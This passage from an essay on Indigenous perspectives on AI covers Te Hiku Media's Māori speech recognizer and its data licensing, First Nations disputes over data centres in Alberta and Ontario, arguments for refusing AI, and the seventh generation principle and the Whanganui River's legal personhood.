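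By 2017 Te Hiku had digitized thousands of hours of recordings. It wanted iwi members to be able to use them online, since 84 percent live outside the Far North, but transcribing the elders' speech was slow. A speech recognizer could do most of the transcription, but training one requires recordings with matching text, and Te Hiku had transcribed few of its recordings.

Te Hiku avoided this problem by starting from text. In a 2018 campaign, it asked volunteers to read Māori sentences aloud on a website. The Northern Advocate reported that the first few days brought in 400 users but only one hour of recordings, when Te Hiku thought it needed about 200 hours. Keoni Mahelona, who is Hawaiian, and Peter-Lucas Jones, who is Māori, lead Te Hiku's work on AI. Their paper *Indigenous ASR* (2020) reports that the campaign collected more than 300 hours in ten days. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps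 Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* adds that more than 2,500 people read over 200,000 phrases, an average of about seven minutes each. Te Hiku's later papers give the total as nearly 400 hours, which may include recordings that arrived after the ten days.

### How the recognizer learns

Training works roughly like this:

1. The software cuts each recording into very short slices and measures how loud the different pitches are in each one.
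2. A neural network uses these measurements to guess the text. Its first guesses are nonsense.
3. The training program compares each guess with the correct text and slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make the correct text more likely.
4. It repeats this over all the recordings many times.
5. Developers test the network on recordings that it has never processed.

Te Hiku built its first speech recognition model with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla, and later moved to a newer design from NVIDIA. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The current version handles both Māori and New Zealand English. It has about 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion in the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech model.

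### Word error rate, worked through on one sentence

Developers usually score a recognizer by its word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the recognizer replaced with wrong ones, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number in the correct text.

A good example comes from FLEURS, a set of recordings that developers use to test recognizers in many languages. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), describe a Māori speaker in FLEURS who misread a sentence about what a teacher wants students to do. They quote fifteen words of it. The speaker read the last six correctly, but made mistakes in the first nine:

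| Written | I | ētahi | wā | ka | tino | hiahia | te | kaiako | kia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud | E | ētahi | wā | kia | tino | haehae | kē | kaiako | ki |

Five words are wrong and none are missing or added, so the error rate is 5/15, or 33 percent. The worst mistake turns *hiahia*, "to want", into *haehae*, "to slash".

In this case the speaker made the mistakes. But FLEURS treats the written sentence as correct, so a recognizer that transcribed the speech exactly would get an error rate of 33 percent.

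### Te Hiku's own test

Duncan and colleagues, who work at Te Hiku, found many other problems with FLEURS. Its sentences are translations from Wikipedia, and the only four that mention Māori people are about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The translator used *taumaha*, which describes something physically or emotionally heavy, for the "heavy" in "heavy traffic". Two of the dataset's four speakers have poor pronunciation.

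Te Hiku therefore made its own test, Te Taumata, from interviews, radio and community meetings.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori part) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Kind of language | Mostly conversation | Translated encyclopedia text |

The most important part of Te Taumata has four native speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. Te Hiku wants its tools to reflect how this generation spoke, because learners hope to sound like them.

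The error rate of Te Hiku's speech recognition fell from 27 percent in the first version to 10 percent by 2024. News reports usually give accuracy instead. Te Ao Māori News' *Google fails to deliver campaign promise to fix Maori pronunciation* (2022) puts it at 86 percent, and Scoop (2024) at 92 percent. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* dates the 92 percent to 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the 86 percent reported a year later. In May 2026, *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* still reported 92 percent for Māori, with 82 percent for bilingual speech. At 82 percent accuracy, nearly one word in five is wrong, which is a serious weakness because Māori speakers often switch between Māori and English.

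Outsiders can't easily check these figures because Te Hiku doesn't release Te Taumata. Te Hiku drew both the test and much of the training data from the same archive, which probably favors its own system. Duncan and colleagues also acknowledge that the test leans toward the northern dialect.

As Te Hiku's recognizer improved on older native speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is a poor test. They may be right, but the recognizer also did slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech in Te Hiku's own test, so some of the decline could be real. Te Hiku accepted the loss because its community prioritizes the older sound. But Te Hiku also says younger speakers and learners are the most likely to use the technology.

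### When a better score wasn't good enough

Besides measuring error rates, Te Hiku has two or three language specialists read the output before each release. Leoni and colleagues describe a case in which the specialists stopped a release.

The recognizer had been losing text when a second person started speaking. The team fixed this and the error rate improved, but the specialists noticed new spelling errors. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had still spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which combines the words for "dance" and "front" and makes no sense.

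The same version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can start a sentence. The specialists were willing to release it with that fault because either word was grammatical, but they would not release a recognizer that failed on the speech of the five tribes it was for.

The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the network to write every *h* sound as the letter *h*. They added about 90 hours of the volunteers' recordings, which include many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificial bilingual speech. This fixed the spelling and lowered the error rate further.

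A company that serves a hundred languages could also hire language specialists, but it probably wouldn't delay a release because of one regional accent in one of those languages. Of the projects described so far, this is the clearest case of community control changing what an AI system does.

### The guardianship license

Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of its recordings, not their owner. The Māori word for this kind of stewardship is *kaitiakitanga*, from *tiaki*, to care for or guard. Te Hiku's kaitiakitanga license requires that anyone using the data respect the people it came from, and that any benefit go back to them.

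Open-source licenses let anyone use, change and pass on software for any purpose, including profit. Te Hiku objects that most Indigenous people lack the resources to take advantage of this, so openness mainly helps those who already have computers and engineers. Under its own license, people have to ask Te Hiku for permission, and it decides according to *tikanga*, or Māori custom.

The terms differ by tool. Kukutai (2024) describes the restrictions on Papa Reo, the service that lets other programs use Te Hiku's recognizer. Te Hiku Media publishes separate terms for Kaituhi, its transcription website, and for Rongo, its pronunciation app.

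| Tool | Who is the guardian | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo | Te Hiku, for the service itself | No surveillance, tracking or building collections of Māori language data |
| Kaituhi | Whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian | No using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models |
| Rongo | Te Hiku, for the recordings users share | Te Hiku may use them to improve its own models, for purposes that fit its values and help revive the language |

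The Kaituhi terms could be awkward for other Māori groups. If a tribe elsewhere in New Zealand used Kaituhi to transcribe its own elders' recordings and then trained its own speech recognizer on the transcripts, it would remain the guardian of the recordings but would break the license unless Te Hiku had given permission. Te Hiku collaborates with others who work on Māori speech recognition, so it may well agree.

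Volunteers from around the country contributed to the 2018 campaign, but an organization belonging to five northern tribes looks after their recordings. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan's team built an artificial Māori voice from less than eight hours of one woman's recordings. Keegan is discussing handing guardianship of the voice to the three tribes the speaker is connected to, "rather than the university", an arrangement that is much easier with one speaker than with 2,500.

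Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology expert, argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori ideas about property, and has proposed five new licenses based on Te Hiku's. Te Hiku calls its own license a work in progress.

Te Hiku built its first recognizer with DeepSpeech, which Mozilla chose to release as free software, but declined to share in turn. This could be criticized as benefiting from open source without giving back, but Te Hiku's recordings, unlike software, contain personal memories, such as a grandmother talking about her childhood.

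### The dispute over Whisper

Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that technology companies tried to buy the rights to Te Hiku's data, and Te Hiku turned them down. Jones recalled that earlier generations had the language beaten out of them, and added, "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

The license can't prevent companies from collecting Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in September 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, over four times what the volunteers recorded in ten days.

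*OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) was Te Hiku's response to Whisper. Willison (2023) quotes its main questions, including where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave it the right to release something made from that data. OpenAI published Whisper for anyone to build on, so it could not take back copies of the model even if it later regretted using the Māori audio.

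On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user mmitchell took up the complaint in *Māori language governance & removal*, proposing that OpenAI consult Māori and retrain Whisper without their language. A reply pointed out that the proposal was posted on the page for an English-only version of Whisper.

Removing the Māori language from OpenAI's free tool would respect the objection, but it would take the tool away from any Māori speakers who want it. Chandran reports that such technology can help preserve and revive languages, but that taking data without consent could distort Indigenous cultures and deprive people of their rights. Putting a broadcast online for people to hear does not mean agreeing to its use in a product. Even if OpenAI could not have asked every speaker for consent, it could have asked broadcasters, who are easy to find.

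### How general models perform on Māori

ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech software, has published error rates for several recognizers on the Māori part of FLEURS:

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 15.6% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 36.5% |
| Google Gemini Flash 2 | 42.3% |
| Deepgram Nova 2 | 99.9% |

ElevenLabs ran the comparison, and its own model, Scribe, came first, so the results call for some caution. Te Hiku's 10 percent comes from a different test, so we can't conclude from these numbers that its recognizer beats Scribe. The numbers are also for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

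Whisper makes mistakes on more than a third of the words despite its 1,381 hours of Māori training audio. Perhaps much of that audio was of poor quality, or wasn't really Māori. This supports Te Hiku's view that carefully chosen recordings are more useful than a larger amount of indiscriminately collected online audio. But Scribe's much lower error rate shows that a general system can transcribe Māori fairly well, at least on FLEURS, so Te Hiku's lead may not last.

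### Whether to share the data

Control has benefited Te Hiku. Nine of the eleven people on its data science project in 2024 were Indigenous, and speakers of the language decide when a recognizer is ready. Control may also be why Te Hiku has data at all, since it credits its success in collecting recordings to the trust it has built with Māori communities. If it sold the recordings, its next campaign might attract far fewer volunteers.

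Working with a large company doesn't guarantee good results either. A 2017 campaign called Say It Tika ("say it correctly") aimed to correct how Google Maps pronounces Māori place names. Five years later, Te Ao Māori News reported that Google had not fixed the problem. Jones supported the aim but said Māori people with the right expertise should have been involved.

However, if Te Hiku refuses to share its recordings, companies still train general models on other Māori recordings, which may be worse. Jones told Scoop it was unacceptable that global companies still lag in pronunciation. Te Hiku's recordings might well help, but Jones considers the lack of fluent speakers on the companies' teams a bigger problem, and they could hire some without Te Hiku's data.

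Many Māori will use whatever assistant comes with their phone. If it misspells their words, a better recognizer from Te Hiku in Kaitāia helps only if they seek it out. Te Hiku's recognizer mainly transcribes, while a general model can also translate, explain and answer questions. Building a Māori system that does all of this would cost far more. Even Keegan's artificial voice depends on a Wellington company that donated hosting and computing power for a year.

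*He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* also acknowledges that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may end up keeping it from their own descendants. Te Hiku responds by sharing on its own terms. About 20 Māori radio stations use its media platform, Whare Kōrero, and each station decides who can access its material. In a similar arrangement, RNZ, the national public broadcaster, agreed in 2024 to let Te Hiku use old radio recordings to improve its transcription tools.

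The case for withholding is strongest for the elders' interviews, because they contain family knowledge and many of the people interviewed can no longer be asked. It is weaker for the test, Te Taumata. Te Hiku could run each new general model on it and publish the scores, as it has already done with several versions of Whisper, and would not need to share any recordings. The scores would show Māori speakers which assistant understands them best and might embarrass the developers of the others into improving them.

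### Proposals from 2026

Large AI companies now want more data on smaller languages, so more communities will face the same choice as Te Hiku. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation brought together Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation and dozens of other organizations to make AI more accessible in these languages, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026).

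UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, favors "data commons", in which communities jointly set the conditions for using their language and cultural data. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarizes the conclusions UNESCO published on October 21 from a meeting it held in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group. A related six-month program will train and mentor five or six Indigenous-led projects. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* lists the same three organizations as the program's founders.

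Several tribes could ease the problem of small datasets by pooling their recordings in a commons with shared rules, and as a group they would have more bargaining power than one radio station. But the proposal is not binding, and AIthropology Lab points out that Microsoft is participating alongside the communities that are supposed to set the terms.

Māori organizations have started projects of their own. In February, Keegan argued for "sovereign AI", which he described as "keeping the technology within your own environment", according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (2026). Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026) describes a framework Taiuru released in March to help Māori communities judge whether an AI system fits their customs and respects their control of data. Waatea News' *Māori-Led AI* reports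 that Toitū AI and Te Puna Ora o Mataatua announced a partnership in August to develop AI based on tikanga. The partnership is too new to have results.

Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, works on data that outsiders already hold. At the Indigenous Tech Summit in November, she compared today's data collection to the surveying and taking of Māori land (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Craig expects companies to take Māori knowledge, then charge Māori people to learn about their own ancestry. The comparison is imperfect because copying a recording leaves the original in place, while taking land deprives a family of its use. But a family can still lose control over who hears the recording and who profits from it.

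Craig traces how families in Wairarapa, in the south of the North Island, have regained control of their data. People at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place there, are now considering how to recover data that others took about their land and water, and how to store it on their own land. Craig scheduled a three-day gathering there, starting on December 11, to discuss what Māori control of data could look like.

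## Data centers on Indigenous land and the case for refusing AI

Amber Craig's comparison with land-taking was about data, but AI companies also need land for the data centers that house the computers used to train and run large models. The biggest, called "hyperscale" data centers, can use more electricity than a city. Indigenous governments have to decide whether to fight them, host them or build smaller ones of their own.

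### Wonder Valley

The investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build the world's largest AI data center campus, Wonder Valley, about 40 kilometers south of Grande Prairie in northern Alberta. His partner, a local government called the Municipal District of Greenview, announced the project in December 2024. The press release promised off-grid gas and geothermal power (Appel, *First Nation says it wasn't consulted*).

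The campus would cost $70 billion and need 7.5 gigawatts of power, according to Weisberg (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation*. MacPherson (2026), in *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews*, puts the power requirement at nine gigawatts.

Cabin Radio's *Concern in NWT about impact of Kevin O’Leary’s Alberta AI data centre* reports a University of Calgary estimate that the project could emit 25.7 to 30.5 megatonnes of greenhouse gases a year. All of Canada emits around 700 megatonnes a year. The estimate is about right for a campus that runs on gas at full power. Running at 7.5 gigawatts for a year takes 65.7 million megawatt-hours. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the campus would emit about 26 megatonnes.

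Alberta has licensed Greenview to take up to 6 million cubic meters of water a year from the Smoky River. The finished campus would need 24 million, according to *O’Leary data centre faces setback in court* (Appel, 2026). Averaged over a year, the license allows 190 liters a second, and the whole campus would need 760. Whether the river can spare this much depends on how low it gets in a dry summer. In July 2025, Greenview declared an agricultural disaster because of drought and grasshoppers.

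### What Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objects to

Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which has about 4,000 members, says the site is on its traditional territory. In an open letter to Alberta's premier, *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation Concerns over AI Data Centre in Traditional Territory* (Sunshine, 2025), Chief Sheldon Sunshine writes that members have traplines in the area, rely on the Smoky River for water, and have few other places left to practice their way of life. He asks the province to stop using the land this way without the Nation's free, prior and informed consent.

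The letter relies on Treaty 8 of 1899, which Sunshine describes as an agreement to share the land. In the written text, First Nations instead surrender the land, keeping the right to hunt, trap and fish there except on tracts that the government takes up for purposes such as settlement and mining. But Canadian courts have ruled that the government must consult First Nations before it takes up treaty land, so Alberta may have had to consult them even under its own reading of the treaty.

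Walker (2026), in *O’Leary Digital appeal adds new front*, summarizes the court record. Together with Sunshine's letter and Weisberg's report, it gives this sequence:

- **May 2024:** The Nation asks Greenview for talks about its plans for the land and gets no reply.
- **November 2024:** Alberta decides that it doesn't need to consult the Nation. The Nation finds out only in January 2026, after a disclosure order.
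- **December 2024:** The Nation learns about Wonder Valley from press releases.
- **February 2025:** Greenview applies for the water license. Four days later, Alberta's minister for Indigenous relations tells the Nation that no one has applied.
- **April 2026:** Alberta's Environmental Appeals Board dismisses the Nation's appeal against the license, finding it "not directly or adversely affected".
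- **August 2026:** A judge refuses to throw out the Nation's court challenge to the license. O'Leary's company appeals.
- **September and October 2026:** The Nation files two more challenges, one to Alberta's decision to exempt the project from an environmental impact assessment and one to the level of consultation.

The company had argued in August that the Nation should have named it in the case, because an agreement with Greenview gave it a stake in the license. But it gave the court a copy of the agreement in which only five of the 59 pages were readable. The judge ruled that the company "cannot withhold basic information" and then blame the Nation for not knowing about it. Greenview's chief administrator says the hidden parts are commercial information protected by law.

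Alberta usually consults First Nations when it sells public land, but this land went first to Greenview, which is selling it to O'Leary's company. The Nation says the province is using this arrangement to evade its duty to consult, according to ILR Today (2026).

The company told Walker that it remains "fully committed" to the project and that the August ruling doesn't change its plans. It promises skilled jobs and tax revenue on its website, according to APTN News' *Sturgeon Lake Cree considering legal action over proposed AI centre*. The appeals board's finding is the best support for the province's side, but it was about the water license, not the heat, emissions or loss of hunting land.

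The court was due to hear the water case in December 2026. None of the rulings before then stopped the project or settled whether Alberta should have consulted.

Sunshine asks the province and O'Leary for the designs and technical reports so that the Nation can assess them, as it would for any other project of this size. He doesn't object to AI itself.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The standard Sunshine appeals to comes from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which directs governments to consult Indigenous peoples, through those peoples' own institutions, to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their land. Canada's legal duty to consult is weaker. The government has to listen and sometimes change the project, but it can usually go ahead without agreement.

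| Part | What it would require at Wonder Valley | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The Nation decides without pressure, including the pressure of a deal others have already made | Provincial staff had been helping O'Leary's team with regulations for months before the announcement |
| Prior | Talks take place before the land sale and the water license | Alberta decided against consultation before the public knew about the project |
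| Informed | The Nation sees the designs and an assessment of the water use, heat and emissions | Alberta exempted the project from an environmental impact assessment |
| Consent | The Nation can say no | Alberta offered it 15 working days to respond to the plans |

A common objection is that this gives a few thousand people a veto over a project worth billions. A farmer who won't sell has the same power over a developer, although a government can expropriate the farm and pay compensation. It is also unclear who has to consent when several nations use the same land or river, and a second Alberta project shows how hard this can be to settle.

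### A Cree nation that wants a data center

Woodland Cree First Nation plans to buy a partly built gas power plant about 40 kilometers northeast of Peace River and use it to run a data center called Mihta Askiy. At 650 megawatts, it would have less than a tenth of Wonder Valley's power. Chief Isaac Laboucan-Avirom told the Western Standard that the project "exemplifies our role as stewards of the land", and the Nation's leaders see it as a step toward economic reconciliation.

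One member, Ben Whitehead, welcomed it in a public comment, *The start of a whole new era* (Whitehead, 2026). Whitehead writes that the reservation needs one major project "to get the ball rolling" for future generations, and compares this one to the Canadian Pacific Railway, which was "the start of Canada". The railway also brought the settlers who took over the prairies, so other Cree people may view the comparison less favorably.

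It isn't clear how much control the Nation would have. The Western Standard describes the business as majority-owned by the Nation, but the Government of Alberta lists the project's leader as Cree Ative Datacenter Corp GP, which an outside developer wholly owns. Both can be true, because the general partner, or "GP", in a limited partnership usually runs the business even if others own most of it. The Nation could then earn much of the money without making the decisions.

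The neighboring Lubicon Lake Band No. 453 says the site is on its territory too. In its letter to the federal government, *Mihta Askiy Data Center Project* (2026), the band complains that the developer's approach to the band has fallen short of free, prior and informed consent, and that the government wanted comments before providing any money to help nations prepare them. The band asked for a full federal assessment. Six weeks later, the government decided that no further assessment was necessary, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Mihta Askiy Data Center Project* page.

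A resident of Fort Chipewyan, which is downstream, told the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada that taking more water from the Peace River watershed would harm a delta where low water already makes it hard to reach hunting and fishing grounds. So a project can have one First Nation's consent and still face much the same complaints as O'Leary's project.

Other First Nations face similar proposals. *Energy firm apologizes to Bigstone Cree Nation* (Khanna, 2026) is about the company planning a gas plant and data center near Wabasca, also in Alberta.

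A data center can also be small. Wiikwemkoong, an Anishinaabe community of about 4,000 people in Ontario, installed one in 2025 that is about the size of a single-car garage. Chan (2026), in *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center*, reports that two fans cool the center's four racks of servers. The community is moving its health data and recordings of Anishinaabe speakers there from a Microsoft data center in Toronto. Its chief, Tim Ominika, wants the rights over data that the OCAP principles describe, and says the community will be cautious about using AI.

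People can still disagree about data under local control. Wiikwemkoong has also added 700 surveillance cameras and a fleet of drones, and some residents worried about their privacy.

### The argument for refusal

Honor the Earth, a Native-led environmental organization in the United States, opposes generative AI itself as well as the buildings. Its executive director, Krystal Two Bulls, who is Oglala Lakota and Northern Cheyenne, and Joseph White Eyes, of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe, explain why to Hayes, in *You Can’t Drink Data*. They describe an "AI death cycle", a play on the industry's term "AI lifecycle":

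1. Companies mine metals for chips and servers, often on or near Indigenous land.
2. Data centers take land and water, and their demand for electricity keeps coal and gas plants running and brings new nuclear ones.
3. Developers train models on people's words, images and ceremonies without permission.
4. Governments use the results for surveillance and war.

Two Bulls and White Eyes don't discuss kinship with machines. Biber, a citizen of the Little Traverse Bay Bands of Odawa Indians, comes closer in *Data Centers and AI Are a Betrayal of Indigenous Lifeways*, writing that AI strengthens an economy that treats people as "consumers" and not as "relatives within a living world".

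We can combine these objections into an argument about kinship. A proper relationship begins with consent and gives something back, but people make generative AI by taking land, water and knowledge without consent. Welcoming AI as a relative would therefore excuse this taking while it continues. Kite also links AI to mines but concludes that people should build computers differently, whereas the refusers would stop building AI. Some guests at Pechawis's dinner party had similar doubts.

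The argument gives a community good reasons not to welcome the next data center. It is less convincing about kinship, because how a being came into the world doesn't settle whether it is a relative, just as a child born of conquest is still somebody's grandchild. Every phone and laptop also depends on mining, including the ones Honor the Earth uses to organize. Two Bulls partly answers this by distinguishing hyperscale data centers from the server rooms most tribes already have, which Two Bulls thinks are all they need. Wiikwemkoong's chief makes the same distinction.

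Some of the claims go too far. Two Bulls says generative AI is for militarism and not for teaching languages or making work more efficient, but companies sell it for all of these. White Eyes says AI will never learn Native languages accurately. Te Hiku's speech recognizer is a partial counterexample, but it only transcribes, and White Eyes also worries about chatbots that invent ceremonies.

The claims about jobs are easier to check. Two Bulls says the developer's own postings for a data center in Rapid City, South Dakota, promise two full-time jobs after construction. *Data Colonization*, a podcast from All My Relations, compares profiting from data centers to selling carbon offsets. It argues that a company can pay one tribe to protect a forest and use the credit to keep mining on another people's land. Likewise, a tribe that profits from a data center may be passing the harm to Indigenous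 people near the mines.

These organizers work through councils, courts and treaties, whereas the anti-futurist manifesto rejects both treaties and appeals to governments. They have had some success. The Muscogee Nation's council voted against turning 5,500 acres of tribal farmland in Oklahoma into a technology park, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Peoples Push Back as Data Centers Expand Across North America*. Honor the Earth helped the Seminole Nation resist a data center startup, as Futurism's *Dark Deeds* reports.

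They also have Indigenous opponents. Honor the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network accuse the National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, of promoting generative AI at its annual convention without explaining the risks. They want the Congress to stop for three years while it studies the effects. They say their protests got a resolution supporting generative AI postponed.

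### Whether refusing leaves the design to others

People who build AI for their own communities can reply that companies will make AI anyway, so refusing it leaves its design to others. Lewis has said that Indigenous people should adapt AI tools and eventually build their own. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that participants at the Indigenous AI Gathering in July 2026 discussed how to do this without extracting data.

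*Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a "paradox of participation". Models reflect their training data, including its racism. They may misrepresent a community that stays out, but taking part may require the community to give companies more of its knowledge.

The reply is a good defense of Te Hiku, whose language specialists stopped a release because of spelling errors. It doesn't help Mihta Askiy much, because hosting computers gives a nation no say over the models that run on them. The case for Mihta Askiy is about income. A nation could refuse a data center and still train a small speech recognizer, so refusing one doesn't mean giving up on designing AI.

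Refusal can also influence design if enough communities refuse and companies have to offer better terms. But a developer may go elsewhere. On the All My Relations podcast, Ashley LaMont of Honor the Earth says the company behind Project Blue came back with a new approach after a local government rejected the project.

Better evidence could settle parts of this disagreement. If Mihta Askiy opens, researchers could check how many Woodland Cree members have permanent jobs there after five years, how much the Nation has earned, and whether it has ever overruled the general partner. Developers say that closed-loop cooling systems reuse their water, while Two Bulls says that they still lose some and need flushing. Published meter readings would help resolve this dispute. Researchers could also track how many of the projects that communities rejected were canceled and how many moved nearby.

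For languages, they could compare similar groups of learners, some using an AI tool and others following Honor the Earth's slogan, "Ask your auntie, not AI". A few years later, they could test how well each group speaks with elders.

This would help a council whose members mainly want to know whether the developer's promises are true. It would not persuade someone who thinks it is wrong to profit from a mine that harms another people, however many jobs the data center provides.

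## Duties to future generations: the seventh generation principle and the Whanganui River law

A council that checks a data center's promises after five years is looking further ahead than most. The Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), a confederacy of six nations from the region around Lake Ontario, are famous for the principle that leaders should weigh each decision by its effect on the seventh generation to come. New Zealand took a different approach in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person with two people to speak for it. Both are forms of stewardship that don't depend on predicting the future well.

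### What the Great Law contains

The seventh generation principle belongs to the Great Law of Peace, the oral constitution of the Haudenosaunee. Guesses about when the law began range from 1142 to 1500. Arnold and Bigtree (2025) name three nations that still follow it and govern themselves independently of the US Bureau of Indian Affairs: the Onondaga, the Tuscarora and the Tonawanda Seneca.

Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, gave the best-known modern statement of the principle. He wrote in 1980 that one of the first mandates chiefs receive is to relate every decision to the welfare of the seventh generation. This instruction is for officeholders to use in council. Indigenous Corporate Training's *What is the Seventh Generation Principle?* describes a looser, popular version, in which today's decisions should lead to a sustainable world seven generations from now, and criticizes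 marketers for using it to sell everything "from dish soap to cars".

The written transcriptions of the Great Law don't contain the often-quoted words requiring leaders to consider the seventh generation "in every deliberation". The closest passage in the version that the archaeologist Arthur Parker published in 1916 is advice to a new chief. The chief must keep in view the coming generations, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground". The number seven in this passage refers to the thickness of the chief's skin, which must be "seven spans" to protect against anger and criticism.

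This doesn't mean the principle is a modern invention. Parker relied heavily on a manuscript that the chiefs at Six Nations in Ontario had declined to approve, and the chiefs wrote their own version. No single English text can settle what an oral tradition contains, and Lyons learned the tradition by taking part in it. Still, there is better evidence for a duty to the unborn than for the number seven.

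Vine Deloria Jr., the Dakota philosopher whom Kite quotes, disliked the popular reading. According to the Lumbee political scientist David Wilkins, Deloria thought the seven generations were the three before one's own, one's own, and the three after it, from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren. Those are about as many generations as a person can know. Deloria was not Haudenosaunee, so his reading is weak evidence about the Great Law, but it makes the duty easier to act on and adds duties to past generations. Kyle Whyte's idea of spiraling time also places the living between ancestors and descendants.

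The two readings can lead to different conclusions. If a generation is 25 years, great-grandchildren are about 75 years away and the seventh generation about 175. A waste container that lasts a century would protect the great-grandchildren but not the seventh generation.

Neither period is long enough for waste that stays dangerous for 10,000 years. If people in 2200 also look seven generations ahead, the horizon moves forward with them. This can protect a forest, because each generation can decide again to leave it standing, but the people of 2200 may be unable to undo our decision to bury waste.

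The principle also specifies whom leaders should consider, but not how much weight to give each generation or what those people will want. It is most useful for needs that leaders can predict. Someone planning for us in 1851 could not have imagined a server farm but could have guessed that we would want clean water. *What Does Seventh-Generation Thinking Mean?* (Gadoua, 2024) introduces the principle through the Thanksgiving Address, which opens Haudenosaunee gatherings and reminds people of their duty to live in balance with "each other and all living things".

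### A river as a legal person

The Whanganui flows from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. According to the introduction to the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, the Whanganui tribes' claims arose from how the Crown took control of the river. The Crown's actions included removing minerals and traditional structures and diverting the headwaters for hydroelectric power. The tribes and the Crown signed a settlement in 2014.

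The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* put the settlement into law. It defines Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole", which includes the river's tributaries, its bed and its "physical and metaphysical elements". It then sets out four values, which the tribes call *kawa*:

- The river is a source of spiritual and physical sustenance.
- It flows as one whole from the mountains to the sea.
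- "I am the River and the River is me", meaning that the tribes have an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility for its health.
- Many streams and communities make up one river and work together for its well-being.

None of the four mentions future generations. The law protects them indirectly, by protecting a river they will also depend on. The World Future Council gave the law an award in 2025, and Te Ao Māori News' *Groundbreaking New Zealand law wins global award* (2025) describes it as a leading example of reform for future generations.

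A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, such as a company. Parliament also transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua, so the river now owns much of its bed. It can register as a charity, and the Auditor-General audits the office that speaks for it. The next section discusses whether an AI system could be a legal person.

That office is Te Pou Tupua, "the human face" of the river. Two people hold it jointly. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and a government minister nominates the other, but both must act in the river's interests, not the government's.

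Suppose a council has to decide whether a company may take gravel from a tributary. The law works roughly like this:

1. The council checks whether it is using a power under one of the Acts on Parliament's list, and whether the decision affects the river.
2. If so, it must take account of the river's status and the four values. For some Acts it must "recognise and provide for" them. For others it need only "have particular regard to" them, which is weaker.
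3. It may treat the river's status as the deciding factor, but it keeps its discretion and must stay within the purpose of the Act it is applying.
4. It must explain in its written decision how it met these duties.

The council could refuse the gravel permit for the river's sake, or grant it and write a careful paragraph about the river.

### The bridge that waited in a paddock

One of the first tests of the law was a bridge for cyclists and walkers at Upokongaro. The district council had already planned the bridge when it applied to change its permit in 2018. An official told the Whanganui Chronicle that the council realized only then that the riverbed under the bridge belonged to Te Awa Tupua. The council had to ask Te Pou Tupua for an easement, a right to use someone else's land. RNZ's *Upokongaro cycle and pedestrian bridge opens after long wait* (2020) reports that the 2.5-million-dollar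 bridge sat in a paddock from late 2018 while the council consulted again. It opened in December 2020.

Gerrard Albert, who chaired the Whanganui tribes' trust, told the Whanganui Chronicle that the bridge and the removal of some powerlines over the river were the law's first tests. The council needed permission for the bridge because of who owned the riverbed, just as it would need a farmer's permission to build on the farmer's land. That requirement didn't depend on the law's four values.

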